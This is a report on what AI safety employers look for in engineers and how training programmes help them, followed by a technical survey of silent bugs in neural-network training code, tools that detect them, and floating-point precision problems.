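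All of Anthropic's engineers at the time had been strong software engineers before joining, but machine-learning knowledge was not a firm requirement. Many also had experience with distributed systems or numerical computing, or read machine-learning papers comfortably, but several had only one of these advantages or none.

The replies showed some of what the test left out. One developer with almost no machine learning experience asked how far off they were. The Anthropic engineer estimated a few months of full-time study for someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability, and a longer, less predictable time for anyone else. Another reader pointed out that finding a worthwhile change to make is hard because it takes a thorough knowledge of the library's weaknesses. A self-taught web programmer had spent four frustrating years looking for a way into the field.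 Many people wanted to do the work, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had recently received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine-learning bootcamp. The shortage was of people who were already very good at the work.

Passing the test would be strong evidence that an engineer can navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase. But a person could pass it without having designed an experiment, and by 2024 employers were putting more weight on experiments. In the winter and spring of that year, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others for the MATS mentoring programme. Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted people the interviewers called "Iterators", who run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. These teams had a long backlog of experiments and preferred people with a strong background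 in machine learning. Iterators hired from outside the field could need six months or more of further training.

According to yams and colleagues, the companies still set a very high bar for software skill in almost every role, because many developers would struggle in codebases as large as theirs. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team complained in a comment that the interviewers had undervalued research engineers, without whom one of the team's main papers would have been impossible. One of the interviewers replied that research engineering was largely a job for Iterators. The disagreement was therefore partly about labels, and both sides wanted people who could build the system and run the experiment.

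### The gaps employers named in 2025

MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. For technical work, they named gaps in:

- writing code suited to different time horizons
- navigating large production codebases
- learning existing infrastructure quickly
- coordinating and communicating across teams
- machine learning, at the depth a bootcamp teaches
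- research taste, which MATS described as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop

Writing for different time horizons presumably means knowing whether a script only has to last an afternoon or colleagues will depend on it for a year. In a job advertisement, Anthropic similarly wants an engineer who builds research tools to balance robust, maintainable systems against moving quickly.

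The interviewees were describing candidates in general, including people from universities and short research fellowships who may never have worked in a large codebase, so not everything on the list is a skill that software engineers lack. An engineer with ten years in industry has probably had more practice than most applicants at navigating code, learning infrastructure and coordinating with other teams, and is more likely to lack machine learning skills and research taste. Engineers' usual mistake with time horizons may even be the opposite of the one the interviewees described, because someone trained to write code that lasts can spend a week polishing an experiment that fails on its first run.

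The jobs that best suit those strengths may be hard to enter from outside. MATS found that at the leading AI companies, researchers test new safety ideas, while production engineers build the successful ones into the models that customers use. For example, a production engineer has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. This work takes senior software engineering skill, and the companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. Someone with strong engineering skills and little research experience might therefore do better to join such a company in an ordinary software job and transfer later, though MATS gave no figures on how often that happens.

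Hiring from outside had become very selective. Organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so even those with spare money looked for recruits who could work with little guidance from the start. Employers were most persuaded by having worked with the candidate themselves, or by a strong recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew. Even a three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether someone could work independently or only did well under close supervision. This puts software engineers at a disadvantage that has little to do with skill, because their former managers can vouch for their code, but the people hiring usually don't know those managers.

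Interviewees also thought that AI tools were raising the standard people had to meet. In their experience, senior engineers noticed and corrected a coding agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for research taste and judgement to rise. Controlled trials would be needed to establish whether experienced engineers gain more from these tools, and the forecast about demand is even less certain. When a reader asked how well the predictions from 2024 had held up, the interviewer said nobody had formally checked, but they seemed to have pointed in the right direction.

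Both sets of interviews are summaries of impressions with few counts, so nobody outside MATS can tell whether three or 20 of the 23 people mentioned large codebases. Managers also see only the applicants who reach them. Still, the interviewees make the hiring decisions, so their opinions affect who is hired even if they are wrong about which skills matter.

### What job advertisements require

An advertisement commits an employer a little more than an interview does. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), posted in March with a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, is for a team that runs experiments to understand and steer the behaviour of powerful AI systems. Anthropic looks for significant experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, so software alone can satisfy that line. It also wants some experience of contributing to empirical AI research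 and some familiarity with technical safety research. A longer copy of the advertisement, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist*, lists as merely desirable:

- having written research papers
- experience with language models
- experience with reinforcement learning
- experience with complex shared codebases and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines

Employers often complained to MATS about large codebases, so it is odd to see them among the extras, perhaps because the team can teach someone its codebase faster than it can teach them to do research.

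Another advertisement, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, is more demanding. It is for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Applicants need only a year of professional Python programming, but they must already have completed a substantial project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering and the design and analysis of experiments on leading language models. A software engineer with ten years of experience but no such project would be ineligible.

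In an advertisement for work on the alignment of its production models, Anthropic asks for a master's degree or doctorate in a relevant field, or equivalent experience, as well as a history of implementing machine-learning research and experience of training models. Experience of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, is desirable but not required. By contrast, a senior engineering job at the AI Security Institute requires production-quality Python, cloud infrastructure, Kubernetes and job-scheduling software for shared machines, but only familiarity with machine-learning tools. Many experienced infrastructure engineers could apply for it without retraining.

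In the three research advertisements, employers ask for evidence that the applicant has done research before. Applicants can show this with a finished project but not with a course certificate, which supports Carey and George's advice to start building early. None of the advertisements explicitly lists advanced mathematics in its main requirements, although a degree requirement may imply some.

### Coding tests and mentors' ratings

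MATS has also compared applicants' test scores with their later performance, which is better evidence than employers' impressions. Applicants to three successive rounds took the same general coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the round, compared with 50% by chance. Among those admitted, however, the scores had almost no relation to their mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

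Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, so we can't conclude from the ratings that coding skill doesn't matter in research. Suppose a programme scores coding and research out of 10 each and admits anyone with a total of at least 15. An applicant with 6 for coding needs at least 9 for research, while an applicant with 10 for coding needs only 5. Among those admitted, the weaker coders will tend to be the stronger researchers. Coding could then look useless, or even harmful, even if mentors valued both skills equally. In addition, none of the ratings measured code directly. They covered research execution, knowledge of the subject and of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

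The result is still a good reason not to rank strong candidates by a general coding test, and MATS (2026) recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it. Other information in the application predicted mentors' ratings little better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, everything measured at the application stage explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three rounds.

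For its summer 2026 round, MATS scored applicants who wanted to do experimental research. Research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Technical ability covered machine-learning engineering (17.5% of the total score), software engineering (10.5%) and mathematics (7%). MATS also cut the research skills mark by 40% for applicants whose experience was in a distant field.

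According to MATS, mentors working on control and oversight, which aim to keep AI systems safe by monitoring and restricting them, favoured software engineering and soft skills, while those working on interpretability favoured mathematics and research skills. This difference may explain part of the disagreement among engineers about how much mathematics to learn, and it gives someone with a software background a reason to consider control first.

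MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a test that tried to measure research taste directly by asking applicants to assess an imaginary research direction. Among the 393 people who took it, results had a correlation of 0.03 with the overall skills score. Mentors shortlisted 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom one. So the test measured something that mentors wanted and the skills score did not capture, unless seeing the grades influenced the mentors. The paper has no results yet on how well those people went on to do research.

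### What a training course changes

ARENA teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety in London, over four weeks plus an optional introductory one. Participants mostly work in pairs on structured programming exercises, with teaching assistants at hand. ARENA sends out preparatory exercises on PyTorch and linear algebra beforehand. The course then runs as follows:

1. An optional week covers the basics of neural networks, including how to compute gradients and train a model in PyTorch.
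2. Participants build and train a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and study its internal workings.
3. They implement reinforcement-learning algorithms, and train language models on human preferences.
4. They design evaluations and build agents out of language models.
5. They spend the last week on a small research project, such as replicating a paper or extending it.

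Seven of the 29 participants in the seventh run of ARENA's course, in January and February 2026, were software engineers. ARENA counted only one software engineer among the 26 people who finished the eighth, in May and June, although four had worked professionally as software engineers for more than a year. Far more of the eighth group came from doctoral programmes or were already working on AI safety. The results therefore describe a mixed group of learners, and neither report gives separate figures for engineers.

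Participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the course and again on its last day. The table shows the averages.

| Subject | January: before | January: after | May: before | May: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 6.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
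| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |

Every average rose by 2.3 to 3.6 points. The participants surely learned something from a month of exercises with expert help, but these numbers don't measure how much. After one week on reinforcement learning, the January group rated their confidence in building an agent with PPO, a standard training algorithm, at 9.0 out of 10, while Winter was still finding serious faults in a reinforcement-learning project after most of two years. The participants may well have been able to repeat the exercise they had just done, but that is much easier than finding out why a new program doesn't learn. The ratings also depend on people's idea of an expert, which a month among researchers can change. When ARENA asked the May group to look back at their first ratings, most thought them broadly accurate, but a significant minority felt they had underrated themselves,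 which would make their gains look too large.

Participants also estimated how long the same material would have taken them alone. Both groups said between nine and ten weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The May group thought reinforcement learning would have taken the longest, at 3.3 weeks, and evaluations the shortest, at 1.3 weeks. An engineer studying alone could use these as rough guesses for planning. One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

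ARENA reported no confirmed jobs resulting from either the January or the June course by its last day. At the end of the January course, four people were in hiring processes for technical safety jobs, and one of them credited the course. In June, six people had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but ARENA notes in a footnote that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those credited the course. Hiring takes months, so a survey a year later would be far more informative.

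Even a good result a year later would be hard to interpret without a comparison group. Suppose 40% of participants had safety jobs by then. If 35% would have found one anyway, the course helped 5% of participants, but if only 10% would have, it helped 30%. The first case is more plausible than it would be for ordinary applicants because ARENA used a coding test and interviews to choose its January participants from about 370 applicants and its May participants from 571. People who can pass that selection would probably do better than most without any course.

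Selection also limits who the results apply to. ARENA says its course is unsuitable for true beginners, and it picks people who already program well and care about AI safety. An average web developer like those in Cai and Guo's survey might gain less from the same four weeks, or learn more from an easier course.

A survey of former MATS participants has a further bias, because people chose whether to answer it and those with good news are more likely to. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS treats the survey's results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves. Even so, the answers fit what employers told MATS interviewers about references, and suggest that such programmes help newcomers partly by making them known to the people who hire.

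ARENA could get a rough comparison group with little effort by asking people who were selected but couldn't attend where they are working a year later. There were nine for the January course and eight for the May one, all absent for personal reasons, and they had passed the same tests and interviews as the participants. The group is small, and some may have stayed away because they had just found a job, but they resemble the participants far more closely than the rejected applicants do. ARENA could get stronger evidence by choosing at random among applicants close to the threshold and following both those it admits and those it turns down.

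Participants' complaints are useful even without a comparison. In May, some found that the week on evaluations gave them less immediate feedback on whether they were on track than earlier weeks had. Some had learned to build an evaluation but were less sure when to trust its result. They wanted ARENA to explain what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose baselines and judge whether a difference is statistically significant.

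## Studies of bugs: tensor errors that raise no exception

Researchers learn little about silent bugs from surveys, so they also study code. They collect faults that programmers have reported, or plant their own, and work out what went wrong and which check would have caught it. Some of these faults are simple enough to trace by hand.

### A subtraction that compares too much

Broadcasting is the rule by which a library automatically stretches tensors of different shapes to fit one another. The library lines up the two shapes from the right. Where one tensor has length 1 or lacks the dimension, the library repeats that tensor's values to match the other. Programmers rely on this constantly, for example to subtract a single average from a million numbers.

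Suppose a model returns its predictions for three examples as a column, with shape (3, 1), while the targets have shape (3). The programmer subtracts one from the other and expects three differences. The library repeats the column three times across and the targets three times down, and returns a 3 by 3 table in which every prediction meets every target. If the predictions and the targets are both 1, 2, 3, the squared differences are:

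| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only the diagonal matters, so the true mean squared error is 0. The code averages all nine entries and reports 12/9, or 1.33.

Training then makes a perfect model worse. Because the code compares each prediction with all three targets, the loss is lowest when every prediction equals the targets' mean, 2. At that point each row of the table contains 1, 0 and 1, and the reported loss is 6/9, or 0.67. The code raises no exception, and the engineer sees the loss fall by half and then level off, as it does in many healthy runs. Meanwhile, the true error has risen from 0 to 0.67.

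With other data, the loss levels off at the variance of the targets, their average squared distance from the mean. A model that predicts the same value for every input and stays at that loss may have this bug. But a model whose inputs contain no useful information would do the same, so a newcomer could easily blame the data.

### An average of averages

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a batch is too big for a GPU's memory, the program can split it into parts, compute the gradients for each part, and add them up before changing the weights. In the example in Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for a widely used library, four parts of 8 passages each act as one batch of 32.

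Suppose a batch is split into two parts, one with 10 tokens and an average loss of 4, the other with 90 tokens and an average loss of 2. The average over all 100 tokens is (40 + 180)/100, or 2.2. A program that averages within each part and then averages the two results gets 3, because it gives each token in the short part nine times the weight of a token in the long one. How the engineer splits the batch then affects what the model learns, although it should make no difference.

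Widely used training libraries contained this error until October 2024. The clearest account is *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a post by two brothers who develop the training library Unsloth. They trained with 16 passages per update, split into different numbers of parts, and the loss was always higher with more parts. Researchers had found the same gap when they added up the gradients in the more precise FP32 format, which was evidence against the popular theory that rounding error was the cause. When the brothers removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves for all the splits coincided, so the division had to be the cause. Their correction first counts the tokens in the whole batch, then divides each part's total loss by that number. In the example this gives 40/100 + 180/100, which is 2.2 again.

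The post's proof that the faulty loss is always too high assumes that every passage has the same total loss whatever its length, which gives short passages a higher loss per token. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can also be too low. If the short part had a loss of 2 and the long part 4, the true average would be 3.8 and the faulty one still 3. An engineer should therefore look for a loss that changes with the split, in either direction.

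Daniel and Michael credit someone named Zhaofeng with finding the problem in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with finding it again in 2024. Others ran into it independently. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user noticed that the loss of the first update depended on how the batch was split, and traced this to averaging over sequences of unequal length. Hugging Face worked on a correction to its own training code within days of the post, but anyone who writes their own loss function still has to understand the error. In a later forum question, *Clarification on Recent Changes to Loss and Gradient Accumulation*, jiosephlee asked whether a custom loss function now had to divide by the number of items, and took that number to be the batch size times the number of parts. That would count passages, whereas the correction needs the number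 of tokens.

### Five checks and what each rules out

Experienced engineers look for such faults by running a series of checks, roughly from least to most effort. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) credits the check on the initial loss to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who also recommends having the model memorise a single batch in his 2019 recipe for training neural networks. In his guide to debugging reinforcement learning, Andy Jones suggests tiny environments that each test one component. In one of them, every game lasts a single step and gives a reward of 1. The part of the agent that predicts rewards should soon output 1, and if it doesn't, the choice of actions can't be the cause.

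The easiest check is to assert shapes, which means writing into the code what shape each tensor should have, so that the program stops if a tensor's shape differs. An assertion before the subtraction would have caught the broadcasting bug, but it can't catch a mistake that leaves the shape unchanged. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Amazon uses to check training software. The system found a library that swapped the rows and columns of some weights when it loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The matrices were square, so their shape didn't change.

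The second check compares the first loss with its theoretical value. An untrained language model should spread its probability about evenly over its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can produce. The usual loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is about 1/50,000, so the first loss should be near ln 50,000, or 10.8. A value of 5.4 suggests that the program divides by twice as many tokens as it should, perhaps because it counts the padding added to make short passages as long as the longer ones. A value of 43 suggests that it adds the average losses from four parts of a batch without dividing by four. This check does not catch the average-of-averages error, because every token starts with about the same loss, so the weights make no difference.

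A pretrained model should start with a much lower loss than an untrained one. Loaded correctly, gpt-oss-20b had a first loss of 1.48, but with the swapped matrices it had 17.08. Even a uniform guess among a million tokens would give a loss of only 13.8, so the model was doing worse than random guessing. Yet its loss then fell, and the run passed the training-stability check in Wen and colleagues' system. An engineer who checked only whether the loss was falling would have continued the run. An unusual first loss isn't always caused by a bug, though. Gwardys found well-known image models whose standard starting weights make them overconfident and give a first loss two to six times the expected value.

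If the first loss looks right, the engineer trains on one small batch until the model has memorised it. Failure points to a learning rate of zero, a wrong sign, a broken link between the loss and the weights, or a loss that measures the wrong thing. The test needs to require a loss of nearly zero, because the broadcasting bug still lets the loss fall from 1.33 to 0.67 and would pass a test that required only some improvement. The batch also needs at least two different examples, because with only one the table of differences has a single entry, which is correct. Gwardys tried a looser test, which required the loss to fall by 10% within 100 steps, and it caught only 22% of planted bugs. A stricter target would presumably catch more, but it would still miss a model that ignores part of its input or confuses the examples in a batch, as long as the model can memorise them.

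The fourth check is whether a language model's predictions depend on later tokens. In training, the model processes a whole passage at once and predicts each token from the ones before it, while a mask hides the later ones. If the mask is missing, the model can copy the token it is supposed to predict. Its training loss is then very low, but it writes poorly because there are no later tokens to copy when it generates new text. To test the mask, the engineer runs the model on a passage, changes the sixth token, and runs it again. The outputs at the first five positions must stay the same. Dropout must be off because it would change the outputs at random.

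The same trick works between examples. The tool torchtest2 replaces one example in a batch and checks that the outputs for the others don't change. Gwardys used this check to find a bug in timm, a popular library of image models. One of its models cuts each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. With two images and two windows each, the windows came in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B. The second window of image A therefore received the summary of image B, and the prediction for an image depended on the other images in the batch. Both orders have the same shape, and the mix-up doesn't show in the loss curve.

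The most thorough check compares the program with a trusted implementation, layer by layer, on the same input. Rounding error makes even two correct programs differ slightly, so the engineer needs to know how much difference is normal. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measures this by running the trusted program twice, the second time with its input changed by about the size of one rounding error. In its examples, real bugs caused differences of around 100 times that size. Wen and colleagues set their limit at four times the normal variation. Correct runs reached 3.44 times and faulty ones started at 4.35, a gap narrow enough that a weaker fault could pass.

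An error in the first layer corrupts the input to every later layer. To find the source, TTrace feeds each layer the same made-up input in both programs, so only the faulty layer gives a different output.

Applied to four of the bugs above, the five checks should give these results:

| Check | Broadcast subtraction | Average of averages | Swapped square matrix | Visible later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
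| Assert shapes | finds it | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| First loss | misses it | misses it | finds it | misses it in an untrained model |
| Memorise one batch | finds it if the target is near zero | misses it | probably misses it | misses it |
| Change a later token | misses it | misses it | misses it | finds it |
| Compare with a trusted implementation | finds it if the comparison includes the loss | finds it if the parts differ in length | finds it | finds it |

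The check in the last row can't always replace the others, because researchers often work on something new, for which no trusted implementation exists. They can sometimes switch the new component off and check that the rest matches the old model exactly, but this leaves the new component untested. Engineers can also test for the average of averages more easily than the table suggests, by splitting one batch in two different ways and comparing the losses, as the forum user did by accident.

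### Which faults programmers report

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) developed a classification of faults that later studies still use. They read 477 Stack Overflow discussions and 582 issues and code changes from GitHub projects. Only 149 of these 1,059 items concerned a fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners supplied another 226 examples. The classification has 92 types of fault in five groups, covering model structure, tensors and inputs, training, GPU use, and use of library functions.

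The posts and code changes yielded 21 cases of a wrong tensor shape, while the interviews yielded only 5. The interviews yielded 14 cases of too little training data and 12 of wrong labels, compared with 0 and 1 in the posts and code changes. Missing preprocessing, which includes Rahtz's forgotten normalisation, was common in both, with 11 cases in the posts and code changes and 22 in the interviews. Error messages probably explain much of the difference again, since a wrong shape usually produces one and wrong labels don't. Several of the interviewees were among Stack Overflow's most active answerers, and they agreed that its questions don't fully represent the problems developers meet at work.

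Another 21 developers said which groups of faults they had met and how much effort these took to deal with. Of those who had met wrong tensor shapes, 71% said the effort was low and nobody said it was high. Of those who had met problems with training data, 78% said it was high. So the shape errors that dominate public questions mostly take little effort to deal with. The survey had no separate question about shape errors that broadcasting conceals, which probably take much longer.

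Humbatova and colleagues first looked at a random 100 of the bug reports and fixes they had gathered from deep-learning projects, and 97 concerned general programming bugs unrelated to deep learning. They filtered such items out, so the 92 types cover only bugs specific to deep learning. A software engineer who joins one of these projects can be useful from the first week by fixing general programming bugs, although a count of fixes doesn't show how much time each one took.

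Researchers have since built collections of faults that others can run, mainly to test debugging tools. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, first released in December 2024, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) checked how faithful five of these collections are to the original bug reports. For each of 305 faults, they checked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data matched the report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 met every condition. They then dropped the data requirements for tensor errors, tried to run 90 faults, and reproduced 49. A tool's score on such a collection may therefore be a poor guide to how it would do on the bugs people really had.

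### Where silent errors come from

Unlike a classification of all faults, the 88 training errors with known causes collected in *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) were all silent. Users' own code accounted for 32% of them and the training framework for another 32%. The rest lay in mathematical operations (12%), hardware and its drivers (12%), compilers (8%) and other places. An engineer used to trusting the compiler and the standard library would have to learn to consider both as possible sources of a bug.

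However, this sample probably understates the share of users' own mistakes. Seventy of the 88 errors came from GitHub, largely from the issue pages of libraries such as PyTorch, where people report faults in the library. Someone who finds a mistake in their own training script has no reason to report it there.

One such mistake in the collection is a missing instruction to clear the gradients. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones until the program resets the total to zero. In the one-weight model from the first section, the first gradient is −18 and the second should be −14.76. Without the reset, the second update uses −32.76, more than twice the correct value. The loss falls faster at first, reaching 2.2 after two steps instead of 4.1, but on the fourth step the weight overshoots its best value of 3, and after the fifth the loss is back up to 4.7. A newcomer would probably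 lower the learning rate, which would slow the swings but leave the bug in place.

The most expensive case involved BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. The system split most layers across several GPUs but kept full copies of some small ones, and the copies were supposed to stay identical. A library limited the size of the gradients only for the copy on the first GPU, so the copies slowly drifted apart without disturbing the loss. The team noticed after 10 days, while looking into a different error, and needed 9 more days to repair the weights. Hugging Face later restarted training another model, SmolLM3, because of a fault in how the training system split work across GPUs.

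A machine learning compiler rewrites a model's code into a faster version, and it has to produce a new version whenever something relevant changes. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) studies cases where the faster version silently computes something else, and reports that earlier work had mainly examined users' code and libraries. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe a case where the compiler failed to check one condition, so a model stopped learning if the developer ran it for one step without computing gradients. An engineer can test for this kind of fault by running a few steps with the compiler off and comparing the results.

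### Tools that look for silent bugs

Several research groups have tried to automate the search for these bugs. An early attempt, *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), turned a catalogue of common mistakes into checks that run during training. Newer tools differ mainly in their standard of correctness.

TrainCheck, the tool in *Training with Confidence*, derives rules from records of how working example programs run, then checks a new program against those rules as it runs. For example, copies of a weight on different GPUs must be equal, and an update must change the weights. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size caught two between them, both cases in which the model had stopped learning entirely.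 A tool that checks tensor shapes caught one.

TrainCheck missed one error in which the program miscounted its steps and stopped early, and one that damaged the saved checkpoint while training continued correctly. It tracks only the model and the code that updates it. It can't inspect compiled code, and because it records only whether tensors are equal, not their values, it can't detect a badly chosen learning rate. After it had learned from five or six examples, fewer than 2% of its rules raised a false alarm on working programs, but six examples can produce thousands of rules, so even this rate can mean many false alarms. In one real case, TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, of which 52 pointed to the bug. The user had created the optimiser, the component that updates the weights, before another library replaced the model's weights, so the optimiser was updating weights the model no longer used.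 Most of the useful alarms indicated that no update was happening, but a person still had to work out why.

TTrace uses a single-GPU version of the same model as its reference, on the assumption that simpler code is more likely to be right. Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested it on Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training language models on many GPUs, and a companion library. It detected all 11 silent bugs they had reproduced from past reports. They then tried many combinations of settings on the latest versions and found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. Two of the 11 old bugs scaled the loss wrongly when several GPUs shared the work, an error similar to taking the average of averages.

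TTrace took 54 seconds to detect a bug in how the GPUs divided up the table that turns tokens into numbers. With that bug, the loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of training, to drift 3% from its correct value. The main limit of TTrace is that the single-GPU version has to fit in one GPU's memory, so engineers have to test a smaller model than the one they mean to train. It also misses any mistake that both versions contain. Detecting 11 out of 11 bugs is weak evidence about bugs in general, because all of them came from two libraries and had already been diagnosed.

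A third approach, torchtest2, runs 18 checks on a model and one batch of data, typically in about a second. It needs no example programs or second implementation. The checks include the value of the first loss, whether the model can memorise a batch, and whether every weight receives a gradient. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. It caught 78% of the bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that tracked 100 steps of training. It also reported a failure in 6% of the models before he planted any bugs, and some of those reports were correct. For instance, three language models from Hugging Face's library ignored the mask that marks filler tokens.

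Real bugs were much harder for torchtest2 to detect. Of 28 reproduced PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow, 13 stopped with an error message, 6 were questions rather than bugs, and 9 were silent. In principle, torchtest2 could find only three of the silent ones, and it flagged all three. The other six included a program that shuffled inputs and labels separately and one that computed its accuracy on broadcast shapes. Of 18 errors from TrainCheck's public collection, torchtest2 could again in principle find only three. All 17 kinds of planted bug were in the model, its loss or its optimiser, which torchtest2 checks, whereas most real ones were in the code that loads data, runs the training loop or connects the GPUs. An engineer who gets a clean report from torchtest2 should look at that code next.

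Wen and colleagues' system, Plumbline, covers more of that code. It compares each stage of a training run with a reference that the software under test didn't produce, such as the files the model's developer published or a separate calculation in higher precision. In September and October 2026, a coding agent ran these checks on five recent models and three training frameworks, while a human reviewer approved its plans and confirmed its findings. The agent found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training.

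Eleven of the silent problems were in how a framework prepared text. In one, the program left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model never learned to stop. The loss still fell normally because the model was learning everything else. Plumbline can't check code that has no trusted reference, so it left the layers of one new DeepSeek model unchecked. TrainVerify (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower area but goes further, proving mathematically that a plan for dividing a model among many machines computes the same thing as the original model. The proof covers every input, but it can't detect errors in the original model.

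### Faults that nobody reported

None of these collections shows how often newcomers make such errors, because they count only reported bugs and nobody knows how many people wrote similar code correctly. The selection criteria also exclude many beginners. Humbatova and colleagues excluded tutorials and toy programs, partly because they considered Stack Overflow's questions unrepresentative, and Jiang, Zhou and colleagues kept only errors that were well documented and traced to a clear cause. Both studies miss newcomers who never find the bug and conclude that their idea didn't work.

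Plumbline gives a rough idea of how many problems go unreported, because Amazon searched systematically instead of waiting for complaints. By publication, 42 of the 61 problems it found had a public report or correction, and Amazon had raised eight of those first. Other people had therefore raised at most 34, so a study relying on their reports would have missed at least 27, or 44%. The models were new, so some reports might have followed later. The figure also covers only faults in shared software, which thousands of people may use, and other people are far less likely to notice a mistake in one person's training script.

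A more direct study would plant silent bugs in a training program, give the same program to experienced software engineers and experienced machine-learning engineers, and record which bugs each group found and how long they took. It could also give half of each group the list of five checks. If the software engineers with the list did nearly as well as the specialists, the gap would mostly be in knowing what to check, which a newcomer can learn in days.

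## Experiments on numerical precision: why training becomes unstable

Training can fail even when the code has no bugs, because computers store most numbers only approximately. Experiments on rounding give stronger evidence about causes than collections of bug reports do, because researchers can change only how a program rounds its numbers and see whether training still collapses.

### How number formats fail

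A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The exponent selects a power of two, and the fraction sets how far the number lies from that power towards the next. The number 6, for example, is 1.5 × 2², so its fraction is 0.5 and its exponent is 2. Extra exponent bits widen the range of a format, and extra fraction bits bring neighbouring numbers closer together. Most software engineers are used to 64-bit numbers, but neural networks mostly use 32 bits or fewer, which saves memory and lets GPUs calculate faster.

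| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 |

FP16's narrow range leads to overflow. The exponential of 12 is about 162,755, which is too large for FP16, so the program stores infinity. Language models compute exponentials constantly in the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With scores of 12 and 10 in FP16, the first probability is infinity divided by infinity, which gives NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread to the loss, the gradients and, after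 one update, every weight.

The standard fix is to subtract the largest score from every score before taking exponentials. The scores become 0 and −2, their exponentials are 1 and 0.135, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The subtraction divides the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, so the exact answer doesn't change. Library softmax functions do this automatically, but an engineer who writes a new loss function may forget it.

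BF16 has the same range as FP32, but its numbers are much further apart. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1. A weight that should grow from 1 to 4 over a thousand such updates stays at 1. Real updates are usually far smaller. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses a learning rate of 0.000001, and Adam, the most common optimiser, typically moves each weight by about that much per step. BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so these updates would not change a weight of 0.02 either.

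To avoid losing small updates, programs keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. They apply each update to this copy and use weights rounded to BF16 only for the heavy calculations. If a master weight starts at 1, two updates of 0.003 bring it to 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078 in BF16. Small changes therefore add up in the master copy until they affect the model.

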